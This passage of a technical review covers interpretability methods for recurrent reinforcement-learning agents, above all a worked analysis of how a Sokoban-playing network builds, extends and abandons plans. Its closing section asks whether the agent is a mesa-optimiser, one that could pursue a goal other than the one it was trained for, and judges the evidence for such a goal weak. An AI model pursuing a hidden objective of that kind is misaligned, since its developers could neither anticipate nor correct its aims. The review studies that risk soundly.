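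Trained agents can also recover from small disturbances. Li and colleagues had reinforcement-learning agents attempt the same level repeatedly, returning the agent to the start each time without resetting its hidden state. The hidden state settled into a cycle that repeated with each attempt. They then ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny perturbation, and measured the average logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them grew at each step. Over 1,000 steps, this average was mostly below zero for trained agents, which means that the two runs came back together. At −0.1, for example, the gap shrinks by about 10% a step, and less than 1% of it is left after 50 steps. For untrained networks the average was above zero, so the runs moved apart.

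Recovery was much slower in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where the player has to react to moving enemies or fish. A ten-step ablation could therefore cause a brief disturbance in one game and lasting damage in another, so comparing circuits between games would require measuring the recovery time.

### Time windows and changing connections

Two studies make the timing of an ablation part of the search. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) combines interventions limited to a window of time with a local estimate of how strongly each neuron affects the others. The estimate comes from the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each hidden value changes with each value one step earlier:

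$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

For a single neuron with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the Jacobian is $2(1 - h_t^2)$. The effective connection strength is 2 when $h_t$ is 0 but falls to 0.38 when $h_t$ is 0.9, though the weight is still 2. The same weights can therefore form different working circuits at different times.

The researchers checked their method on a ring attractor, a network in which a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons, and recovered the neurons that produce bumps that stay still, travel or jump. On another task, inferring the hidden state of a random process, the circuit they found did as well as the full network. In networks that had to store a value and switch it according to the context, the circuit that maintained the memory stayed the same when the context changed, while a separate gating circuit changed its connections. Averaging over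 the whole run would hide this difference.

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) extends the approach to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior neuroscience dataset. It found that model neurons representing VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, help process unexpected images, and that the effect of ablating them depends on the timing. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the right circuits with high precision and was more robust than choosing neurons by correlation.

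None of these networks is a reinforcement-learning agent. Windowed ablation should carry over to agents easily, since it only requires choosing when to intervene. The Jacobians are riskier, because they describe tiny changes. Consider a neuron that stores one bit using

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$$

The neuron can settle at about 0.995 or −0.995. At either value the Jacobian is about 0.03, so a gradient taken across two steps is about 0.0009, and attribution patching would make the stored value appear to have almost no effect on later ones. But replacing 0.995 with −0.995 reverses the memory permanently. The gradient is small because the memory is stable. Averaging gradients along the path between the two values, as EAP-IG does, would solve this problem if the path had enough points, because the neuron is very sensitive near zero.

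In Li and colleagues' agents, too, small perturbations to the hidden state fade, but larger changes, such as transplanting part of a hidden state, can alter behaviour for a long time. The researchers identified the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the agent's route. When they gave an agent a settled agent's values along only those directions and randomised everything else, the typical time to settle on a good route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they instead randomised only those directions and kept the rest of the settled agent's values, the advantage disappeared.

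### When gates multiply

Gates cause another problem for attribution. In a transformer's residual stream, contributions add up, but a gate multiplies the value it controls. Let a hidden value be the product of a gate and a candidate value, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one:

| Intervention | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the gate in the clean run | −1 | −1 |
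| Corrupt both in the clean run | −1 | −2 |
| Restore the gate in the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore both in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |

The estimates are right for single patches but not for pairs, which is a problem because testing a circuit means ablating many components at once. The product behaves like the AND gates that Chen and colleagues described, so a search that only restores nodes one at a time in a corrupted run would miss both factors.

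One way to simplify the graph is to freeze the gates at their recorded values. If the hidden state starts at zero, the gated update then becomes a plain sum over past steps:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} g_k\right)(1 - g_s)\, c_s$$

Suppose the gate was 0 when the agent saw a cue with the value 5, and has been 0.9 for the ten steps since. The cue now contributes 5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to the hidden state. If the gate had dropped to 0 once in those ten steps, the cue would contribute nothing. This calculation shows where the contents of the memory came from, but not why the network kept them, because the gates determine what is kept. Attribution graphs that freeze attention have the same limitation.

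Some agents also use multiplication to incorporate their last action. Schlegel and colleagues compared several ways of giving a recurrent network this information. The additive version treats the action as one more input. In the multiplicative version, each action effectively has its own weight matrix for updating the hidden state. Two nodes may then have a strong connection after a left turn and none after a right turn, so a circuit averaged over both actions would describe neither case well.

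### Pairs of environment states

Patching an agent also requires a clean and a corrupted input, which are usually two states of the environment. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) uses this method on Leela, a chess network that isn't recurrent. The corrupted position is the original with a small change, such as an added or removed piece, that affects which move is best.

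If the board changes halfway through an episode, a recurrent agent's hidden state still reflects the old board. Patching might then partly measure the agent's response to a wall that has suddenly moved. Running both versions of the board from the beginning avoids this problem, but the agent may soon act differently in the two runs, after which its position and observations will also differ.

A researcher could prevent this by forcing the agent to take the same actions in both runs up to the step of interest. This keeps the histories closely matched, but the agent might never have chosen those actions in the corrupted version. The agent must also have seen the altered detail. In Li and colleagues' mazes, moving a wall does not change the hidden state until the agent is close enough to see it.

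### One action or a whole episode

After an intervention, a language model's next-token scores are usually the end of the experiment. An agent's action changes what it observes next, which changes its hidden state and its next action. There are at least three things one could measure:

| Measurement | What the researcher holds fixed | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next action | Everything before the intervention | The immediate effect on the choice |
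| Later actions with recorded observations | What the agent sees | Effects that pass through its memory |
| Return or success over the whole episode | The starting state | Effects through memory and through the world |

A component could look unimportant for the action and vital for the return, or the reverse. Suppose a task takes 50 correct moves and any mistake means failure. If an ablation lowers the chance of a correct move from 99% to 97%, the effect on each action is small, but the success rate falls from 61% to 22%. In a maze where the agent can turn around, a much larger effect on one action might add only two steps.

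Replaying recorded observations keeps an experiment controlled while letting the memory respond, but it can put an agent into states that it couldn't sustain in real interaction. Li and colleagues took the observations from one successful loop through a level and fed them repeatedly to the agent, starting from 100,000 randomly chosen hidden states. Most runs settled into stable cycles, but most of those cycles produced actions that didn't match the recording. In the real game, these actions would have taken the agent somewhere else and broken the cycle. Only a few isolated groups of hidden states would have reproduced the observations that sustained them.

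Looking only at where an agent goes can hide smaller effects of an intervention. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tried to redirect a maze-solving agent by changing single activations in its policy network. This worked in some mazes, but in others the agent went to where the goal had been in training. In still others, the path probabilities changed but the most probable path did not, so reporting only that path would have made the intervention look like a complete failure.

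Measuring whole episodes also takes many runs if the agent or the environment is random. Suppose an ablation reduces the success rate from 60% to 55%. With 100 episodes with the ablation and 100 without, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, too large to detect the effect reliably. With 2,000 of each, it is about 1.6 points. Testing 14,400 nodes this way would take tens of millions of episodes, so a faster estimate would be useful.

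### Gradients through sampled actions

Ordinary attribution can't estimate effects on a whole episode, because the agent samples an action from its policy and a gradient can't pass through that random choice. Language models that reason in writing have the same problem. Each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so a component might affect the final answer by changing an early step of the reasoning.

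There is a proposal to handle this with policy gradients, a standard tool for training reinforcement-learning agents. Like a learned mask, it gives each edge a number $z$ between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (normal). Let $D$ be the score of a whole chain of reasoning, and $p_z$ the probability that the partly corrupted model assigns to each sampled token $a_t$. Then

$$\nabla_z\, \mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}\left[D \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log p_z(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})\right]$$

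The gradient on the right goes through the probability of each choice instead of the choice itself. If $D$ also depends directly on $z$, its own gradient has to be added. Suppose a model makes a single choice and is right with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $D$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is 0.8, the true gradient is $p(1 - p)$ = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A right answer contributes $1 - p = 0.2$ to the estimate and a wrong one contributes nothing. Since 80% of answers are right, the estimate also averages 0.16 over many samples.

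The full method works as follows:

1. Set every $z$ to the same value between 0 and 1.
2. Sample many chains of reasoning from the partly corrupted model and score them.
3. Estimate the gradient for every edge with the formula.
4. Repeat for other values of $z$ and average the gradients, as in EAP-IG.

Each edge can have one $z$ for the whole chain or a separate one for each step. The formula would also work for a game-playing agent, with actions in place of tokens. The environment's rules don't depend on $z$, so they drop out of the gradient and the researcher doesn't need to differentiate through the game.

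The proposal did not include an implementation, and it may work poorly on long chains of reasoning. Changing one word can completely change the reasoning that follows, so the estimates may be too noisy to be useful without a huge number of samples. Running the model many times with and without a component might be more accurate, but it would require the computation that attribution was supposed to avoid.

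### Masking the weights of DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a recurrent reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to learn how to act. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) trained masks over the agent's parameters to find the parts that store memories and act on them. The resulting circuits kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

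Masking parameters avoids the choice between 96 nodes and 14,400, because a weight that the mask removes is missing at every step. Masking also tests the agent on the task itself, so the result includes the effects of the agent's actions on what it sees later. However, the mask doesn't show when the agent uses a weight or what it stores there.

Sobotka also found that these circuits appear early in training. Applying the masks to partly trained versions of the agent improved their performance. This improvement makes the 0.16% figure harder to interpret. If removing the right weights can make an agent better at a task, then the mask contributes some of the ability, and a masked agent's success doesn't prove that the full agent solved the task in the same way.

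Sobotka used the circuits to choose how to modify the agent's behaviour, and the edits succeeded 90% of the time on average. Because the edits were meant to change the original agent, their success is better evidence that the circuits affect its behaviour than the masked agent's score is. But someone can redirect an agent by changing the right weights without knowing how it remembers a cue or decides where to go.

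## Worked case: the planning circuit of a Sokoban agent

The best-understood recurrent agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Early work showed only that the agent behaved as if it planned. Researchers later read the plans from its hidden state and then found many of the weights that compute them.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Solving levels of any size is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is even harder than planning delivery routes.

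Most experiments use Boxoban, a set of computer-generated levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues sorted the levels into unfiltered, medium and hard sets by discarding those that progressively better agents could solve. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

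Guez and colleagues also designed the architecture, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose hidden state has the same layout as the board, so each channel holds one number per square. The layer updates these numbers with kernels, small grids of weights. The DRC(3,3) has three of these layers, with 32 channels each, and runs through them three times before each action. Each pass is called a tick. The last layer also feeds back into the first at the next tick. After the third tick, a small MLP turns the last layer's hidden state into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The network has 1.29 million parameters.

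At tick $n$, layer $d$ receives the encoded image of the board $e_t$, the hidden state of the layer below $h_{d-1}^n$, and its own previous hidden state $h_d^{n-1}$. From these it computes four gates:

$$i = \tanh\left(W_{ie} * e_t + W_{i1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{i2} * h_d^{n-1} + b_i\right)$$

$$j = \sigma(\cdots), \qquad f = \sigma(\cdots), \qquad o = \tanh(\cdots)$$

The dots stand for the same sum with separate weights for each gate, $*$ is convolution with a kernel, and $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1. The gates then update a second memory, the cell state $c$, and the hidden state:

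$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

Suppose the old cell value at one square is 0.5, with $f = 0.1$, $i = 0.8$ and $j = 0.9$. The new cell value is 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77. If $o$ is 0.9, the hidden value is 0.9 × tanh(0.77) ≈ 0.58. An ordinary LSTM keeps $o$ between 0 and 1, but here $o$ can be −0.9, which would make the hidden value −0.58. Negative values are very important to how the agent abandons bad plans.

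### Extra thinking time

The DRC is model-free, meaning Guez and colleagues didn't give it the rules of the game or a search procedure. They trained it only by reward, and after a billion steps it solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. An agent built to imagine future moves solved 84%, and a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74%.

They defined planning by behaviour. A planner should generalise to new levels, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. To test the last criterion, they forced trained agents to do nothing for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while the network without the grid layout didn't improve.

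The gain doesn't show what the agent does with the extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post by researchers at the non-profit FAR AI, called the same kind of agent a planner. A commenter objected that the agent might be using the extra ticks as a deeper network uses its extra layers, to extract more complicated features from the board, without ever comparing plans.

### Reading plans with probes

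Answering that objection required examining the network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

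Each probe received only the 32 channel values at one square of one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the values from the surrounding squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded plans kept improving over the 15 extra ticks. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. They compare this to bidirectional search, though at this stage they based the comparison on looking at visualized plans.

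They also used the probes to change the plans, on handmade levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the right first move to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
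| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

Reading a plan this way is apparently much easier than working out how the network makes it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question. The AI agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They did best at probing, struggled with interventions, and never discovered that the network plans in both directions.

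In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard Boxoban levels, using a DRC(3,3) they had trained for two billion steps. Their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the hidden state along the probe's direction produced the intended box move in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked. Edits using the agent probe succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures, so the agent seems to plan mainly the box moves and work out its own steps to fit them.

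They also found a probable reason why extra time helps. The agent had no waiting action, but it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The decoded plans were unusually bad when a circle began and improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable times in other levels. When they trained agents that could wait with a smaller penalty, waiting replaced many of the circles.

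But they doubted that the agent was searching, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They saw the agent replace one plan with another, but found no sign that two plans existed at once or that the agent had a mechanism for choosing between them. A probe could read the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but the values it read at individual squares didn't seem to belong to different plans. The number of waiting steps the agent needed on a level was also only weakly related to how much work the level took for A\*, a standard search algorithm.

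### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, returned to the same trained network and did without probes. They looked at all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand and found that many of them simply display the plan:

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
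| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, shown at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, shown on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
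| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

They call the first three groups path channels, which makes 59 path channels and 37 others. (Some channels show a planned move with a negative value, and many are shifted by a square or two from the real board. The examples below ignore both complications.)

To check the labels, they predicted each channel's values from the current board and the moves the agent later made. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real values, compared with 21% when they used only the current board. The boundary of the group is less clear than the table suggests, because the correlation was 48% for the combined channels and 40% for the unlabelled ones, so some unlabelled channels may also carry part of the plan.

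The network has several channels for each direction, partly because two boxes may need to cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels the next 10 to 50. If one box will soon go right from a square and another will later go down from it, the second move is stored in a long-term channel. Meanwhile, the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel through its $j$ gate. Once the first push is over, that inhibition ends and the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

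The hidden state also holds most of the memory. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced different parts of the network with their average values at the first tick of every step. Replacing the cell state cut the solve rate by 21%, and replacing the $f$ gate cut it by less than 3%. Replacing the hidden state or any of the other three gates left the agent unable to solve any level. They could therefore concentrate on the kernels that connect one hidden state to the next.

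### A plan on a small grid

Take a 3×3 patch of open floor with a box in the top left corner and a target in the bottom right. The box can go right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. An arrow marks a positive value in the path channel for that direction:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: → and ↓ | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

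The encoder supplies the first arrows. It marks → and ↓ at the box, and the two pushes that would bring a box onto the target, which are → in row 3, column 2 and ↓ in row 2, column 3. Taufeeque and colleagues could read this from the weights because the encoder consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear function between them. They multiplied the convolutions together with a gate's own kernel to get a single 9×9 kernel that acts directly on the image of the board. Its pattern shows which objects it detects and on which side.

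Extension kernels add the other arrows. One kernel copies a value in the "right" channel one square to the right, since a box pushed right from column 1 will be in column 2. Another copies it one square to the left, since a box pushed right from column 2 may well have come from column 1. The "down" channel has the same pair of kernels running vertically. In this grid, one round completes both routes: the forward kernels fill row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1, and the backward kernels fill row 3, column 1 and row 1, column 3.

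Turn kernels join the straight pieces of a path. A → in row 1, column 2 also raises ↓ in row 1, column 3, where the box would arrive. The turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. The straight kernels would also extend the → in row 3 onto the target and beyond, but the encoder and the channels that mark targets stop it by adding negative values there.

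These kernels encode a small part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push. They also limit how fast a plan can grow, since a 3×3 kernel moves information only one square at a time. But the network can extend a path by several squares per step by using channels in all three layers. On one 20×20 level, the paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

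This fits a later result from Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026). They trained recurrent Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per step, and decoded the agents' plans with the kind of probe Bush and colleagues used. An agent with four layers had more complete plans at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few steps and played almost as well.

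#### Choosing between two routes

Both routes in the grid are equally good, but the box can't go right and down at once. At any one square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, while each direction reinforces itself. As a simplified illustration, let each value become twice itself minus its rival, and keep the result between 0 and 1:

| Round | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|
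| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all mechanism in which a tiny lead for one direction grows until only that direction remains. The extension kernels then spread the choice along the route, so the other path fades. They built a level with two equally good routes and saw both appear in the hidden state before one suppressed the other. When they zeroed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

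#### Undoing a dead end

If a wall is added in row 1, column 3, the encoder still starts a path to the right from the box, but the wall produces a negative value where the path would continue. The extension kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones, so the negative value spreads back towards the box, cancelling the → in column 2 and then the → at the box. That leaves only the ↓ at the box, so the agent takes the other route.

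In a real 20×20 level, the path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels that extend a path straight are stronger. It then hit a wall, turned and hit a second wall. A strong negative value appeared there and spread back along the path until the straight route was no longer the stronger option at the junction. A new path then grew along the other branch and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the value at the second wall positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall.

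### From the plan to a move

Besides a plan for the boxes, the agent needs a plan for its own movement. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so a kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the square where it must start pushing.

The four grid-next-action channels then pick out the part of this path at the agent's square. A channel that marks the agent's position at the first tick helps isolate this part, and the agent-movement channels for each direction suppress the next-action channels for the other three. Finally, a pooling operation copies the strongest value to every square of the corresponding pooled-next-action channel, where the MLP reads it.

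After each move, the plan has to shrink. The new image shows the agent or box in a new place, and the encoder kernels that detect it add a value there that is opposite in sign to the plan. This removes the completed move from the plan.

### Clearing and editing the channels

The first large test asked whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues set a group of channels' carried-over values to zero, but let the network recompute them from the observation and the other channels:

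| Channels cleared | Fall in the solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row matters most because it rules out that the path channels look important only because there are more of them. The agent could still solve some levels with every path channel cleared, as we would expect if it can rebuild part of a plan from the board at each step. Such rebuilding is the general difficulty with ablating a recurrent network.

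In a second test, they edited channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action from the one it had been about to take. They tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
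| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Along the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Along the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are the least surprising because those channels come just before the output. Editing them is a little like restoring only the name movers in the IOI circuit. The box-movement channels beat the box probe by less than four percentage points, and the error ranges overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive rather than causal representation, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement results support this conclusion much better than the box-movement results do. A clearer advantage of reading channels directly is that it shows which weights to examine next.

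The backtracking test covered 512 levels. The researchers looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square's activation had been negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They explain the lower figure by saying that negative values in short-term channels also help the agent choose between routes and avoid hopeless positions, but they didn't filter out those cases to check.

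However, changing −0.6 to +0.6 both removes the signal that should cancel the path and adds one that would strengthen it through the extension kernels. Setting the value to zero would have tested the removal alone, so 85.1% may overstate how often the negative value was the cause.

### Other seeds and earlier checkpoints

A circuit in one trained network might be an accident of its random starting weights. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained four more networks and labelled their channels automatically, according to how well each channel predicted future moves. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (an F1 score of 73.7%). All five networks had short-term and long-term path channels, and their averaged kernels showed the same forward and backward extension. The researchers report the winner-takes-all pattern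 in all four new networks in the main text, but only in most of them in one passage of the appendix. They don't report clearing or editing channels in the new networks, so the replication covers the circuit's structure but not its causal role.

They also followed the winner-takes-all weights through training, using

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another. This measure jumped from −1 to +1 at about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The jump looks more sudden than it need have been. With weights of 0.01 and −0.01 the measure is already +1, because it depends only on the signs once they differ. The weights themselves went on growing long afterwards.

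### Scaling the weights for larger levels

A correct account should predict how the agent fails on boards larger than those it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent could solve zig-zag corridors up to 15×15 but nothing larger, however long it waited. For this test, they replaced the MLP, which only accepts 10×10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next move. The agent fails on larger corridors because activation in the path channels fades as a path gets longer, and beyond 10 to 15 squares the plan can't continue.

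Making the kernels stronger should therefore help. In the main text of the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 lets the agent solve a 40×40 level. The appendix gives a different factor and a less tidy result:

| Factor | Result in the appendix |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solves zig-zags up to 15×15; solves the backtracking level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40 |
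| 1.2 | Solves zig-zags up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40 |
| 1.4 | On the 40×40 backtracking level, the plan gets stuck in a loop and other activations become chaotic |

The factor of 1.4 in the main text looks like a mistake. Even a small difference in this factor could matter a lot, because its effect compounds with each square. If the signal along a path keeps 80% of its strength with each square, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal would grow more than fivefold if the gates didn't limit it, and a negative value from a wall might no longer cancel it.

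The scaled weights included all the kernels of a certain type that update the hidden state, not just the extension kernels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels was less effective. So the fading explains the failure well, but the repair relies on weights that the account doesn't describe.

### How complete the explanation is

The different parts of the account rest on different kinds of evidence:

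| Part | Read from weights or activations | Tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | Their values predict later moves | Clearing and editing |
| Starting segments | Combined encoder kernels | No separate test |
| Extension and turning | Averaged kernels in five networks | Only indirectly, by scaling a wider set of weights |
| Stopping at targets and walls | Contributions to gates in an example | No separate test |
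| Backtracking | Negative values at walls | One level in detail, then 512 levels |
| Choosing a route | Inhibition between directions | Zeroing kernels in one designed level |
| Next action | Contributions to the next-action channels | Editing |

Extension is the central idea, and it has mostly been studied through averaged kernels. The averages have a clean pattern, but many of the individual kernels don't. Some are shifted or have an extra square or two, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that most of the individual box-down kernels they display differ from the ideal.

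They also never ran the circuit alone, as Wang and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. That would mean keeping only the kernels in the account, replacing the others with something uninformative, and counting how many levels the agent still solves. The closest test was clearing the 37 other channels, which left about nine-tenths of the solve rate. But this removed only what those channels had carried over from earlier steps, and they still computed within each step. There is also no test of minimality for single channels or kernels, so nobody knows how many of the 59 path channels the agent needs.

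This account applies to more inputs than most accounts of language-model circuits do. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs each explain one prompt, whereas a kernel does the same thing at every square of every level. Someone who understands the kernel can therefore make predictions about untested boards, as with the fading paths.

Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, which saves steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In 2024, they described a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. The known mechanism chooses between directions for a box, and there may be no comparable mechanism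 that stops the agent from planning to push two boxes to one target.

### Does the agent search, and is it a mesa-optimiser?

The 2025 results remove one of the main reasons for the earlier doubt about search. The hidden state can hold two complete routes at once, and a mechanism selects one of them. The commenter's suggestion that the network merely extracts deeper features is also hard to maintain, at least if it means that the network doesn't compare plans.

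The remaining doubt concerns value. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations in the path channels work somewhat like a value function, because targets feed in positive values, obstacles feed in negative ones and the agent takes the strongest path. But these activations don't predict reward. The researchers showed this by starting the agent with two unfinished paths already in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to complete, the agent chose the longer path. When the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The agent normally prefers short routes only because they connect first.

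It seems sensible to say that the agent searches, though it compares the results crudely. This may not count as search under the strict definition from 2024, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value. But that definition would also exclude breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores outward in all directions and returns the first route to reach the goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the agent shows conclusively that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal search. The worry is that this objective could differ from the one it was trained on. *Pacing Outside the Box* had already applied the label in 2024, when the evidence was almost entirely behavioural. The evidence for internal search is now much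 stronger.

The case that the agent has its own objective is weaker. The path values ignore the cost of each step, so they differ from the training reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. The attraction to targets is built into the encoder kernels and the channels that mark targets. Nobody has shown that the network contains a separate goal that could be changed to make the agent plan just as competently for something else.

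*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, an account of the earlier FAR AI project that led to the Sokoban work, describes a maze-solving network with a similar limitation. The network could connect any two points in a maze, which made it "technically a learned optimizer", but its range of goals was too narrow for researchers to learn much from it about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles a much harder problem, with several boxes and moves that it can't undo. It is fair to call it a mesa-optimiser in the narrow sense that training produced a search procedure nobody designed. But people wanted an example to study so they could learn how a system might come to hold a goal that its designers didn't intend, and the Sokoban agent is much less informative about that.
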